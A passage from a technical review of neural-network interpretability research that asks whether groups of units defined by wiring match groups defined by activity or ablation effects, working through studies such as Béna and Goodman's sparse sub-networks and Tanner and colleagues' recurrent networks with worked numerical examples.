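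The clusters passed all four tests on two ordinary models with about a billion weights each. They failed in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input through only some of its sub-networks. There the clusters matched known types of head better than random partitions by about three standard deviations, but removing the chosen cluster improved the model's predictions. Xu notes that heads can be active together because they share an input, without contributing much to the output. Some of the successes were also modest. In one of the ordinary models, removing five heads raised the loss by 1.85, compared with an average of 0.60 for the random sets, but the model had been right on only 1% of those inputs before the removal.

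*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* covers far more of a model's behaviour. For each of ten million prompts, the study made a quick estimate of the effect of removing each neuron by multiplying the neuron's activation by the rate at which the prediction changes with that activation. It then grouped neurons that ranked highly on the same prompts more often than their individual frequencies would predict.

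A group had to pass three tests to explain a prompt. Removing it had to change the prediction, keeping it while removing nearly all the other neurons in its layers had to preserve the prediction, and those layers had to matter to the prediction. Thousands of groups passed on some prompts. One group of six neurons makes the model favour words that begin with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of the six did almost no harm, but removing all of them changed most predictions. Together, the groups explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. There are therefore many specialized groups, but on most prompts no group passed the tests.

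Weights do serve as a basis for grouping in *MoEfication* (2021), which splits the feed-forward layers of a language model into parts so that only some of them need to run for each input. It aims to put neurons that are often active together in the same part, and offers two ways to do so. One clusters the neurons' incoming weights. The other builds a graph from the activations, in which the edge between neurons n and m has the weight

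Σ_x h_n(x) h_m(x), summed over the inputs on which both are active

The first method treats wiring as a substitute for responses, which is reasonable for incoming weights, since they determine what activates a neuron.

*Modularity in Transformers* (2024) compared MoEfication groups with the neurons that a pruning method identified as important for particular tasks, and found a clear but incomplete match. It also found that similar tasks shared important neurons even in models with random weights, and that training changed the pattern of importance only modestly. Part of the match may therefore come from the model's architecture or the similarity of the inputs. The paper describes its interpretation as somewhat qualitative and recommends more rigorous statistical analysis.

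## If one kind of modularity is imposed, does the other follow?

Imposing one kind of modularity on a network does not reliably produce the other. Two sub-networks with few connections between them can still learn to do the same thing. A network can also learn to keep the activity of its two halves separate while its connections hardly divide into groups. The two kinds have arisen together mainly when training penalized connections or added noise to them and the task had separable parts.

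Most of the studies so far looked for groups in ordinary trained networks. The ones below build the groups in from the start or change the training, so they can test whether one kind of modularity leads to the other.

### Two sub-networks with few connections between them

The most direct test comes from Béna and Goodman's *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), the first version of a study they later revised. They built a recurrent network out of two sub-networks of 100 tanh units. Each sub-network is fully connected internally, but only a fraction p of the possible connections in each direction between the two exists. Each sub-network receives its own image of a handwritten digit for five time steps.

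The network must name the first of two digits if both are odd or both are even, and the second otherwise. A sub-network that recognizes its own digit therefore needs only one more fact, whether the other digit is odd or even. Each sub-network scores all ten digits, and the sub-network with the highest single score decides the answer. The number of connections between the sub-networks stayed fixed during training, but when a connection's weight reached zero, the training method replaced it with a new one in a random place.

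The modularity score Q is easy to work out for this design. With N units in each sub-network, N² connections stay inside it and pN² lead to the other one, so the share of connections that stay inside is 1/(1 + p). Two equal groups would keep half of their connections inside by chance. Therefore

Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1/2)(1 − p)/(1 + p)

The score is 0 when every cross-connection exists and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as they disappear.

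| Share p of cross-connections present | Cross-connections in each direction | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 0.18 | 1,800 | 0.35 |
| 0.11 | 1,100 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.49 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.4999 |

Béna and Goodman used three measures to find out whether each sub-network had specialized in its own digit. Each measure gives a number M(n, k) for how closely sub-network n is tied to digit k.

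- The bottleneck measure places a layer of five units between each sub-network and its scores. After training, it freezes everything except the weights that follow this layer, and retrains those to name digit k. M is the resulting accuracy. Without the narrow layer, retraining worked well even when the recurrent weights were random, so it would have shown nothing about what the sub-network had learned.
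- The weight-mask measure trains a mask, similar to those of Csordás and colleagues, that keeps only 5% of the weights and names digit k as well as possible. M is the share of the surviving weights that lie in sub-network n.
- The correlation measure compares the states of sub-network n on pairs of inputs that have the same digit k. M is the average correlation between the two states.

In each case the specialization of a sub-network is

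(M(own digit) − M(other digit)) / (M(own digit) + M(other digit))

A sub-network's specialization is 0 if it is tied equally to both digits. If its accuracy after retraining were 90% for its own digit and 60% for the other, its specialization would be (0.9 − 0.6)/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.2.

All three measures rose as the cross-connections became sparser, but mostly at the sparsest end of the scale. The bottleneck and correlation measures began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, meaning fewer than 1% of the possible cross-connections were present. The weight-mask measure rose from the start, but not substantially until Q was about 0.4. Béna and Goodman give Q = 0.35 as an example of a high score that is compatible with little or no specialization.

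At a Q of 0.35, 85% of the connections stay inside the sub-networks, but the other 15% still amount to 1,800 connections in each direction. That is enough to tell each sub-network which digit the other one sees, although the task only needs one bit to cross, indicating whether the digit is odd. Q measures the proportion of connections that cross, whereas specialization in this network seems to depend on how much information can cross. Q is also almost flat where specialization changes most, since going from 100 cross-connections to one raises it only from 0.490 to 0.4999. And because it ignores connection strength, a few very strong cross-connections would barely lower it.

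The measures test only the two groups defined by the wiring, so they would miss any specialized set of units that spans both sub-networks.

### Task structure, resources and timing

The published version, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), repeats the test with sub-networks of 25 units, which can solve the task with little spare capacity. It also replaces two of the measures. One is now how well a separate network can read the digit from a sub-network's state, and the other is an ablation test, which replaces the weight mask. For the ablation test, Béna and Goodman train one new network to name a digit from the states of both sub-networks, then silence one sub-network and record the loss of accuracy. This shows which sub-network carries information about the digit, but not how much the original output depends on that sub-network,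 because the test uses a new readout.

As in the main result, specialization was weak even when Q exceeded 0.4, and it rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. With 25 units, a Q of 0.4 corresponds to about 70 cross-connections in each direction out of a possible 625.

The published version also varies conditions other than the wiring, including the inputs. When the two digits were likely to be the same, the sub-networks did not specialize, because knowing one digit gave most of the information about the other. The sub-networks specialized more when the two inputs were letters from separate parts of the alphabet, perhaps because learning to recognize one set of letters helps less with the other.

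The effect of resources on specialization depended on which inputs each sub-network received. When each received only its own digit, the number of cross-connections mattered most. When both received both digits, the cross-connections no longer controlled what information a sub-network had, and the size of the sub-networks mattered instead. They specialized, though less strongly, once they were too small for one of them to recognize both digits. Limited capacity can therefore produce specialization that the wiring alone does not.

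Specialization also depended on how the network produced its answer. Sub-networks that fed a shared set of scores specialized more, and under less extreme constraints, than sub-networks that competed to give the answer. In the competing design, one sub-network often made all the decisions. Because it needed information about both digits, all three measures recorded low specialization. Béna and Goodman point out that a network also divides its work when one part decides and the other supplies context, but their measures miss this division. Some of the low scores may therefore result from defining specialization as each sub-network recognizing one digit.

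Specialization also changed over the time steps of a single input. Using the design with separate inputs and shared scores, Béna and Goodman let the sub-networks start communicating at a chosen moment. With many cross-connections, specialization dropped as soon as communication began and then stayed level. The pictures did not change over time, so there was little more to send after the first exchange. When they added fresh noise to the pictures at every step, each exchange carried new information and specialization kept falling.

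In another experiment, the two digits appeared out of the noise at random times. Both sub-networks first specialized in whichever digit appeared first, including the sub-network that did not receive that digit directly. After the second digit appeared, each sub-network switched to specializing in its own digit, and then specialization declined, faster with more cross-connections. Grouping units by their activity at the last step would show less specialization than grouping them by their activity in the steps just after both digits had appeared.

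Béna and Goodman describe their networks as toys and caution that they did not compare Q with other measures of structural modularity, that they used only two sub-networks and one learning method, and that the task may be too simple for specialization to appear. Their results still provide a counterexample, which is enough to show that a moderately modular weight graph is not sufficient for specialization. The results are weaker evidence of how often larger networks have one without the other.

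### Separate activity with mixed connections

Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, imposed the opposite constraint. Theirs are the recurrent networks from the first section that received one modularity score for their weights and another for their correlations. Before training, they split the recurrent units into two equal halves and kept all the connections between them, but they penalized the network whenever the activity of one half carried information about that of the other.

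The penalty needs an estimate of the mutual information, which a second network supplies. This network, T, looks at the states of the two halves and learns to distinguish real pairs, taken from the same moment, from pairs that the researchers have shuffled. The estimate is

Î = (average of T over real pairs) − log(average of e^T over shuffled pairs)

If the halves are independent, real and shuffled pairs look the same on average and the estimate cannot rise above zero, apart from sampling error. The more one half reveals about the other, the higher T can push the estimate. Training alternated between 20 steps that improved the estimate and one step that updated the recurrent network to reduce its task error, an L2 penalty and Î.

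Tomoda and colleagues used two tasks. In the memory task, a network of 40 units had to remember two independent bits, each switched on or off by brief pulses. In the signal task, a network with gated units received the sum of two chaotic signals, one from the Lorenz system and one from the Rössler system, and had to output them separately. The table shows two values of Q for the same two halves, one calculated from the absolute correlations between units and the other from the absolute weights, each averaged over 20 runs.

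| Task | Q from correlations | Q from weights |
|---|---|---|
| Signal separation, with L2 penalty | 0.375 | 0.088 |
| Signal separation, without L2 penalty | 0.380 | 0.013 |
| Memory, with L2 penalty | 0.299 | 0.114 |

For two groups, the share of correlation or weight that lies within the groups is at least Q + 0.5, and exactly Q + 0.5 if both groups have the same total. So in the signal task, at least 87% of the absolute correlation lay within the halves on average, but only about 59% of the absolute weight did, assuming equal totals. Putting the weights' Q of 0.088 into Béna and Goodman's formula gives p = 0.70, so the weights are divided about as strongly as in a network with 70% of its cross-connections. Béna and Goodman's networks had much more modular wiring than this and showed almost no specialization.

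The penalty did separate the activity of the two halves. An algorithm that searched the correlations for groups, without being given the halves, recovered them almost perfectly, with a normalized mutual information of 0.93, compared with 0.02 for networks trained without the penalty. Tomoda and colleagues did not run the same search on the weights, so they compared two scores for one partition rather than two partitions.

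Mixed wiring is not the only possible explanation for the small weight scores. In half of the memory runs, the weights scored below 0.1. In the one such run that Tomoda and colleagues show in detail, half of the units had lost most of their connections, and the other half did almost all the computation. The disconnected half's activity was mostly noise, so it shared little information with the other half and satisfied the penalty. Q goes to zero when one group holds all the weight, so the score was low because of this imbalance, not because connections ran evenly between two working groups. That run is better described as a failure to divide the task than as specialization without structural modularity.

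The signal task is better evidence, although its networks sometimes divided the three components of each signal unevenly between the halves. The score for its weights also covers only one of the three recurrent weight matrices in a gated network. The other two, which control how much each unit remembers or resets, could contain some of the division missing from the first.

In both tasks the correlation score rose early in training and the weight score rose more gradually. Tomoda and colleagues conclude that specialization comes first and probably drives the reorganization of the weights. The evidence supports the order but not the causal claim, because a network's activity changes in training only when its weights and biases change. Some weight changes must therefore have preceded the separation of activity, but they were evidently too small, or of the wrong kind, to show up as groups in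 the absolute weights. For instance, a unit might receive a positive and an equally strong negative weight from two units in the other half that rise and fall together. The two inputs would cancel in the unit's activity, but both weights would still count in the weight graph. The penalty also acts directly on activity, so one would expect its effect to appear there first.

### Costs for length, noise and number of connections

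Other researchers have applied a general pressure to the network and let the groups form by themselves. *Growing Brains* (Liu, Khona and colleagues, 2023) trained recurrent networks on the 20 tasks of Yang and colleagues, with the 400 hidden units arranged on a 20 × 20 grid. The training loss included an L1 penalty on all the weights and a further penalty on each recurrent weight in proportion to the distance between its two units. Since a network could get stuck with useful but long connections, the method also swapped units between positions when that lowered the distance penalty.

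About 100 units remained important after training, mostly in the middle of the grid. Liu and colleagues grouped them by normalized task variance, as Yang and colleagues had done, and tested whether members of a group were neighbours on the grid. They counted the units with none of their eight neighbours in the same group, and measured how spread out the groups were. They then compared both measures with their values in 10,000 random rearrangements of the same units. The results fell well outside the random range for networks trained with the length penalty, but inside it for networks trained with L1 alone or without any penalty.

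This comparison is between units' responses and their positions, and positions reflect wiring only because the penalty keeps strong connections short. Without a length penalty, a unit's position has no link to its connections, and shuffling the units over the grid would not change the network. The response groups in the network trained with L1 alone could therefore have been densely connected inside and still have looked scattered. Liu and colleagues show that a length penalty makes response groups compact in space and that connections are mostly short, but not that other networks lack structural modularity. They also found a second, smaller peak of strong connections at a longer distance, which they think probably links different groups.

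The results held with the units arranged in a line and with 84 harder tasks. The length penalty balanced accuracy and sparsity better than L1 did on the original tasks with the grid, but the two were about equal in the variations.

Qian and colleagues used noise instead of a penalty on length, adding it to each unit's activation h during training with a variance proportional to |h|^α. Their network had three hidden layers of 32 units and had to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input. With α = 0, the noise is the same size for every unit. With α = 1, its variance is proportional to |h|, as in many real neurons, and with α = 2, its standard deviation is proportional to |h|. Four clear clusters of units with shared inputs appeared in the weights with α = 1 and α = 2, but not with α = 0 or without noise. A network with linear units and no biases did not develop clusters even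 with α = 2.

The reason becomes clearer from the extra error that noise causes in a network with one hidden layer and linear outputs. If w_ji is the weight from hidden unit i to output j, it is on average

ΔL = σ² Σ w_ji² |h_i|^α, summed over outputs j and hidden units i

A network can lower this error by keeping activations small in units with strong outgoing weights. With α = 0, the activations disappear from the error, leaving only an L2 penalty on the outgoing weights. The network can mix the inputs in the hidden layer and unmix them in the outputs without changing that penalty, so nothing favours separate pathways.

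A small example shows the effect of activity-dependent noise. Suppose two hidden units must carry two independent inputs, x1 and x2, each distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, to two outputs, y1 = x1 and y2 = x2. The separate solution uses h1 = x1 and h2 = x2. A mixed solution uses h1 = (x1 + x2)/√2 and h2 = (x1 − x2)/√2, from which the outputs can recover x1 and x2. Because x1 − x2 is often negative and a ReLU would set those values to zero, h2 needs a bias of 1/√2, which the outputs can subtract. The table gives the extra error in units of σ².

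| Solution | α = 0 | α = 2, linear units | α = 2, ReLU units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Mixed | 2 | 0.67 | 1.17 |

With linear units, the two solutions have the same loss, as they do with constant noise. With ReLU units, the bias makes the mixed solution more active on average and therefore noisier, which gives the separate solution an advantage in training. Qian and colleagues found that ReLU units matter for this effect because their output does not level off, unlike that of tanh and sigmoid units. Yang and colleagues also found few clusters in tanh networks, but they clustered units by their responses and did not use this kind of noise, so the difference between ReLU and tanh networks may have a different cause in each study.

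As the noise became stronger, the clusters in the weights became clearer but the error on new data rose. The experiments above used a noise strength that roughly balanced the two. Replacing the noise with a fixed penalty on the product of squared outgoing weights and activity also produced modular solutions. But the number of training examples needed grew exponentially with the number of independent parts of the task.

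If a group of units receives only one input and leads only to one output, removing it cannot harm the other outputs, so clustering by wiring and clustering by the effects of removal should agree almost by definition. Clustering by responses could still divide the group further, because one unit might be active only for positive values of the input and another only for negative ones. Their responses could then be only weakly correlated across inputs even though they belong to the same pathway.

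A third kind of pressure is a limit on how many weights a network uses. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* trained networks with three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units to compute five results from two numbers a and b: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). It then computed a score, M, from the effects of silencing single weights. M is high when each important weight matters mainly for one result.

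Without a penalty, M ended at about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28 in the three blocks of hidden weights. With a strong L1 penalty, it reached 0.88 in the deepest block, but the first block remained only weakly specialized. L1 and the harsher L0.5 penalty left small sets of weights that could do their task almost as well as the whole network. An L2 penalty, which shrinks weights without removing them, left larger sets that did their task less well, and M was lower in the deeper blocks. Some of the sets could also be joined in a new way to carry out a composite calculation without further training.

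M measures the effect of each weight separately, so a high value doesn't show that the weights form densely connected groups of units. This kind of specialization also didn't make the units respond more independently. Correlations between units moved closer to zero most clearly in the first layer, under a weak penalty. Under stronger penalties, more correlations took intermediate values in the deeper layers, where the weights had become most selective. A researcher looking for specialization only in the correlations might have placed it in the wrong layer.

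### Which conditions made them line up?

The studies imposed different things and measured different things, so their results conflict less than a comparison of their conclusions would suggest.

| Study | What the researchers imposed | Measure of wiring | Measure of what the groups do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Béna and Goodman | Few connections between two sub-networks | Q from the number of connections | Reading out digits, ablation, correlation | Specialization only close to the maximum Q |
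| Tomoda and colleagues | Little shared information between two halves | Q from absolute weights | Q from correlations | Clear separation in activity, weak in weights |
| Liu and colleagues | Cost for long connections | Position on a grid | Groups by task variance | Response groups became compact in space |
| Qian and colleagues | Noise that grows with activity | Clusters by incoming weights | The four known parts of the task | Four weight clusters for four parts |
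| *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* | Penalty on weights | Share of weights kept | Effect of silencing each weight | Selective weights, mostly in deeper layers |

Only the first two score wiring and activity for the same groups of units, and in both the researchers chose the groups in advance. None of the five compares a partition found in the weights with one found independently in the responses or effects to compute how well they agree. The table lists two kinds of modularity as arising together when a pressure on one produced signs of the other.

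Limiting the connections between two sub-networks constrains their activity only if it limits the information that can pass. In the extreme case, with no cross-connections and separate inputs, neither sub-network's activity can carry information about the other's digit beyond what can be inferred from its own input. But a single connection can carry a lot of information, so the constraint weakens quickly as connections are added back. Conversely, two sub-networks can have independent activity even with every cross-connection present, as long as the weights are small, cancel out or come from units that are silent when it matters. A complete lack of cross-connections is therefore stronger evidence for specialization than low structural modularity is against it.

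Having a task that could be divided mattered in every study, but it was not enough to make the networks divide it. The parity task splits naturally between two sub-networks, yet they failed to specialize whenever connections were plentiful. The four independent functions of Qian and colleagues are even easier to separate, but the network mixed them without activity-dependent noise. The networks separated the work only when connections or units were scarce, noise was added, or connections were penalized.

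Qian and colleagues conclude that an L2 penalty will not make a network modular, but Tomoda and colleagues needed one to turn separate activity into even modest groups in the weights, raising the score from 0.013 to 0.088. Both can be right because an L2 penalty alone does not favor any particular arrangement of units. Networks with the penalty but no pressure to separate their activity scored about zero. Once something else has made the two halves independent, the connections between them carry little that the task can use, so the penalty can shrink them. An L1 penalty goes further because it tends to set unneeded weights to exactly zero, and the missing connections limit what a group of units can do.

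## Why do the groupings disagree?

Two groupings of the same units can differ because clustering is unstable, and even one method may divide the same data differently from run to run. They can also differ because a unit's wiring, responses and effects are different properties. Even in circuits of two or three units, units that are alike in one of these properties can differ in another.

### Many partitions with nearly the same score

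Several of the studies above look for the partition with the highest modularity score, Q. *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009) showed that many different partitions usually score close to the maximum. Suppose a graph has k groups of similar size with few connections between them. Merging two of the groups lowers Q by at most 2/k², which is 0.005 for 20 groups. There are at least 2^(k−1) ways to merge such groups, or more than half a million for 20, and many of the resulting partitions score nearly as high as the best one. The problem therefore gets worse as a network becomes more modular.

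Their example is a ring of 24 cliques, each a set of five nodes that all connect to one another, with a single link between neighbouring cliques. Putting each clique in its own group gives Q = 0.8674. Merging neighbouring cliques in pairs raises Q to 0.8712, because the expected number of links between any two cliques under the null model is slightly less than the one link that neighbours share. The ring can be paired off in two ways, which have exactly the same Q. However, the adjusted Rand index between them is only 0.40, and their element-centric similarity is 0.5, the same as for the two unrelated groupings of the four-unit network.

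Real networks have the same problem. Good and colleagues collected many high-scoring partitions of the network of chemical reactions in a bacterium and found that they disagreed most about the largest groups. When they merged all but the two largest groups in each partition, almost half of the average difference between partitions remained. The fast Louvain method returned partitions that resembled one another more than those from a slower random search, so an algorithm can give similar partitions each time even when many other high-scoring ones exist.

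Two methods can also appear to disagree because they return different numbers of groups. Suppose one method divides a layer of 64 units into four groups of 16, and another returns two groups of 32, each made of two of the first method's groups. The adjusted Rand index is only 0.49, although the first partition is consistent with the second and just divides the units more finely. The null model can cause a similar problem, as the earlier example of correlated groups of unequal size showed.

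An analyst can judge whether a low agreement score between two methods is meaningful by checking how well each method agrees with itself. The analyst can rerun the clustering with a different random seed or search algorithm or, for responses and effects, compute the similarities separately from two halves of the data. In the ring, a search that ends in each of the two best pairings half the time has an average adjusted Rand index of 0.70 with a second run of itself. A different method that also ended in each of those pairings half the time would average 0.70 against the first, so a score of 0.70 between two methods would not be evidence of a difference, but a score well below the self-agreement of both would be. Training a new network from a different seed does not work as a check, because its units do not correspond one to one with those of the first.

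Lange and colleagues attribute all the disagreement between their partitions to the choice of similarity measure, because they compare partitions only within the same layer of the same network. But their search is partly random, and their main analysis does not compare two runs of the search with the same measure. The agreement within each family of measures and the transferred scores, both described earlier, are partial controls that make random variation an unlikely explanation for the gap between response and effect measures, at least in networks with enough regularization for the response measures to agree.

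### Correlation without a connection

Some disagreement would remain even if clustering were perfectly stable. One cause is rescaling, described earlier. Another is that some functions are represented by directions in activation space instead of by single units. The causes below arise from how signals travel through a network.

The first reason is shared input. Suppose unit A drives units B and C, each with a weight of 2, and every unit has independent noise with a variance of 1. B and C each have a variance of 2² × 1 + 1 = 5. Their covariance is 2 × 2 × 1 = 4, so their correlation is 4/5 = 0.8, although no connection runs between them. A response-based grouping puts B and C together. A method that looks for dense links has no link between B and C to count. The methods of Watanabe and Qian look for similar connections and would group B with C because both receive input from A. Removing B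 may still harm different outputs than removing C.

Subtracting what A predicts about B and C removes the correlation between them, but this requires a recording of A. *Differential covariance* (2017), a paper about brain scans, lists three sources of false connections in estimates based on covariance: shared input from unobserved regions, shared input from observed regions, and covariance that spreads along a chain of connections. The size of a covariance doesn't reliably show whether a connection exists either. *Differential Covariance* (2017), a paper on recordings of single neurons, proves that in a model network without loops, the covariance between two neurons has the same order of magnitude whether or not they are physically connected.

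Recurrent networks have many more indirect routes. In a linear network, the activity x satisfies x = Wx + e, where W is the matrix of weights and e is independent noise with a variance of 1. Solving for x gives x = (I − W)⁻¹e, so the covariance matrix is

C = (I − W)⁻¹ (I − W)⁻ᵀ

The second factor is the transpose of the first. If the feedback is not too strong, (I − W)⁻¹ = I + W + W² + W³ + …, where W² adds up the two-step paths between each pair of units, W³ the three-step paths, and so on. Multiplying this sum by its transpose gives terms for direct connections (W + Wᵀ), shared inputs (WWᵀ) and combinations of paths of every length.

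For example, let units 1 and 2 connect in both directions with a weight of 0.5, and let units 2 and 3 do the same. Units 1 and 3 have no connection. The formula gives

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 3.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Unit 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Unit 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 3.5 |

The correlation between units 1 and 3 is 2.5/3.5 = 0.71, not far below the 0.87 between direct neighbours. Their covariance is 2.5, of which shared input and two-step paths contribute only 0.75 and longer combinations of paths contribute the other 1.75.

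Long paths matter in more realistic models too. *Recurrent Interactions in Spiking Networks with Arbitrary Topology* (2012) studied networks whose units send brief pulses, as neurons do. Indirect paths in these networks contributed strongly to the covariance compared with direct ones, and affected how far across the network the covariance extended. *The dynamics of neural codes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024) proves a relation between the weights and the covariance over long time windows for a linear network driven by noise, and notes that it is a very good approximation for many nonlinear models.

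In general, C alone does not determine W. The covariance between units i and j equals that between j and i, so for n units C contains only n(n + 1)/2 different numbers, while W can have n² different weights. The timing of activity can supply the missing information. *Correlated fluctuations in strongly-coupled binary networks beyond equilibrium* (2015) showed that in a model network, the covariance matrix and its slope at a time lag of zero together determine the weights uniquely.

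### A connection without correlation

A strong connection can also have no visible effect. Suppose A sends a weight of 3 directly to B, and a weight of 1 to C, which sends a weight of −3 to B. The total effect of A on B is 3 + 1 × (−3) = 0. If each unit has its own noise, then

B = 3A − 3(A + noise of C) + noise of B = noise of B − 3 × noise of C

B is therefore uncorrelated with A, and nudging A does not change B. The responses and the effects of small changes agree, but they conflict with the weight graph, where the link between A and B is as strong as any other. Removing C reveals the effect of the direct connection, and B then follows 3A.

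Gating can hide a connection even without exact cancellation. Suppose a network performs ten equally common tasks. Unit U's activation is 1 in the first task, unit V's is 1 in the second, and each is 0 in every other task. The weight from U to V is 5, but another unit, G, also has an activation of 1 in the first task, and its weight to V is −10. In the first task, V's summed input is therefore 5 − 10 = −5, which its ReLU turns into 0.

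U and V are never active together. Their covariance is 0 − 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.01 and each has a variance of 0.09, so their correlation is −0.11. A response-based grouping is unlikely to put them together, whether or not it uses absolute correlations. Removing U does not change V in any of the ten tasks, but a method that groups units by absolute weight treats them as strongly linked. The link would affect V if the network received an input that activated U without G, or if an analyst removed G.

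### Redundant units

The effect of removing a unit depends on which other units the analyst removes with it. Suppose h1 and h2 both copy an input that is 0 or 1 equally often, and the network answers "yes" if h1 + h2 is above 0.5. A third unit, h3, connects to nothing. Removing any one of the three changes no answers, but removing h1 and h2 together makes half the answers wrong.

| Units removed | Correct answers |
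|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| h1 | 100% |
| h2 | 100% |
| h3 | 100% |
| h1 and h2 | 50% |

All three units have the same ablation profile when removed one at a time, so an effect-based grouping cannot distinguish the copies h1 and h2, which produce the output, from the unit that contributes nothing. A response-based grouping puts h1 and h2 together. Removing pairs of units would correct the effect-based grouping here, but if there were ten copies, removing any two would still have no effect. The six language-model neurons for vowels after "an", described earlier, behave much like this example.

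How much damage a removal appears to do also depends on the measure. If the network's output were the sum h1 + h2 itself, removing either copy would halve it, and the redundancy would no longer hide the units' contributions. Lange and colleagues found that dropout produces near-copies, so it should make response groups clearer but single removals less informative, at least when the analyst measures only accuracy.

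### Where correlation groups come from in trained networks

In *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks*, Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues (2023) investigated where the groups in trained networks come from. They trained networks of 100 recurrent units on two tasks. In the decision task, two input units carry noisy streams of numbers, and the network must choose the stream with the higher average. In the go/no-go task, the network must report after a delay which of two signals it received. They grouped the recurrent units by maximizing a version of Q that treats positive and negative correlations separately, so units with opposite activity tend to fall into different groups.

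In the decision task, they found four groups. One group's activity rose with evidence for the first stimulus, and another's rose with evidence for the second. Cutting the first group's connections to the output reduced accuracy to nearly 0% on trials where the first stimulus was the right answer, but had no effect on the other trials. Cutting the second group's connections did the reverse. So in this task, groups defined by their responses also had distinct effects on the output.

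To find out how weights create such groups, Tanner and colleagues first removed the recurrence. They fed random numbers through two input units into 100 other units and found that the boundaries between correlation groups followed the signs of the incoming weights. For example, if x1 and x2 are independent with equal variance, units with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) compute x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, which are uncorrelated. With more input units, the signs alone predicted the groups less well, but the angle between two units' incoming weight vectors still predicted their covariance very accurately.

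In recurrent networks, Tanner and colleagues grouped the recurrent units by the similarity of their weights from the input units, then applied this partition to the same units' correlation matrix in a trained network. Q was 0.33, far above the values for 1,000 shuffled partitions. In a separate test on networks with random weights, they kept the input weights but replaced all the recurrent weights. The correlation matrices remained similar, with an average correlation of 0.47 between them. The similarity of the units' recurrent weights, however, predicted their correlations poorly.

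The Jacobian matched the correlations between recurrent units more closely than the recurrent weights did. It measures how much a small change in each unit's activity now would change every other unit's activity a moment later, so it depends on the network's current state as well as its weights. The table shows how closely several similarity measures matched these correlations.

| Measure of similarity between two units | Task | r with their correlation |
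|---|---|---|
| Weights from the input units | Decision | 0.51 |
| Jacobian, averaged over the course of trials | Decision | 0.40 |
| Jacobian, averaged over the course of trials | Go/no-go | 0.27 |
| Jacobian, near states where activity settles | Decision | 0.13 |
| Jacobian, near states where activity settles | Go/no-go | 0.18 |
| Effect of removing each unit on the network's next state | Go/no-go | 0.59 |
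| Effect of removing each unit on the network's next state | Decision | 0.26 |

The Jacobian values are averages over 50 networks, while the others describe single examples. With an r of 0.51, input weights account for about a quarter of the variation in the correlations. As in the shared-input example, but on a larger scale, clustering only the weights among the recurrent units leaves out one of the main sources of their correlations.

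An earlier version of the study, *Functional connectivity modules in recurrent neural networks*, claimed that modules form spontaneously from asymmetries in the sign and weight of projections. The later version makes the weaker claim that input weights only partly determine the groups, which fits the numbers better. It also reports a similar partial match in brains. Regions of the cortex with similar connections from the thalamus, which relays most sensory signals to the cortex, tended to have correlated activity (r = 0.5 in mice and 0.26 in humans).

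The last two rows of the table seem to contradict Lange's finding that response and effect groupings match poorly, but the two studies measure effects differently. Tanner and colleagues removed each unit in turn, started the network from each state in a grid, and recorded how far the removal moved the network's next state. Two units counted as similar if these distances rose and fell together across the grid. Lange's output sensitivity records which output changes, but this distance does not show which units the removal affected. If two units are equally active in the same states, and one feeds unit 3 while the other feeds unit 4 with the same weight, removing either one can produce the same distances. The measure therefore partly depends on when a unit is active, which builds in some agreement with the response groups.

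A test of the input-based groups is more convincing because it starts from the wiring. Tanner and colleagues gave 100 trained networks a strong artificial signal for one stimulus and gradually cut connections inside a group defined by its weights from the input units. Cutting connections inside one group weakened the network's response to the matching stimulus and had little effect on its response to the other stimulus.

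### Activity that hides the wiring

Liu and colleagues write that modularity in activity can be "ephemerally dependent on the input". Tanner and colleagues trained one network on two tasks and could tell which task it was performing from how correlations in activity divided its units into groups. The weights were the same for both tasks, so no single grouping by wiring could have matched the activity groups exactly in both.

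In *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017) showed that the right input can reveal wiring that otherwise doesn't show in a network's activity. They added a structured term to random weights. In a network of N units, this term is m_i n_j / N for the weight from unit j to unit i, where m and n are fixed lists of numbers, one for each unit. If the products m_i n_i add up to zero, the network's activity without external input shows no sign of this structure, but an input that overlaps with n reveals it.

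A version with four linear units and no random weights shows why. Let m = (1, 1, −1, −1) and n = (1, −1, 1, −1). The activity x_i of unit i is its external input plus m_i κ, where κ is the average of n_j x_j over the four units.

| External input | κ | Activity of the four units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| s × m | 0 | s, s, −s, −s |
| s × n | s | 2s, 0, 0, −2s |

With the second input, the recurrent connections don't affect the activity. With the third, they silence units 2 and 3 and double the activity of units 1 and 4. As s varies from trial to trial, the same weights produce two groups of two units with opposite activity under the second input, and two active units and two silent ones under the third.

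Some wiring groups may not be visible in the responses to any input. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023) describes a network with two inputs and one output whose weights form clusters although the activity of its middle layer shows no structure. This can happen if all middle units have random weights from both inputs, but half of them have outgoing weights proportional to their weights from the first input, and the other half to their weights from the second. Each unit responds to its own mixture of the two inputs, so the responses form no matching groups, but each half of the layer carries a different input to the output. An analyst has to look at incoming and outgoing weights together, or remove one half of the layer at a time, to find the division.

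Clark, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks*, developed a theory for larger recurrent networks that generate their own activity. They built the weights of a network of N units from M simple patterns, each with a strength D. They then defined the effective rank, which indicates how many patterns dominate relative to the size of the network:

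effective rank = (M/N) × (average of D²)² / (average of D⁴)

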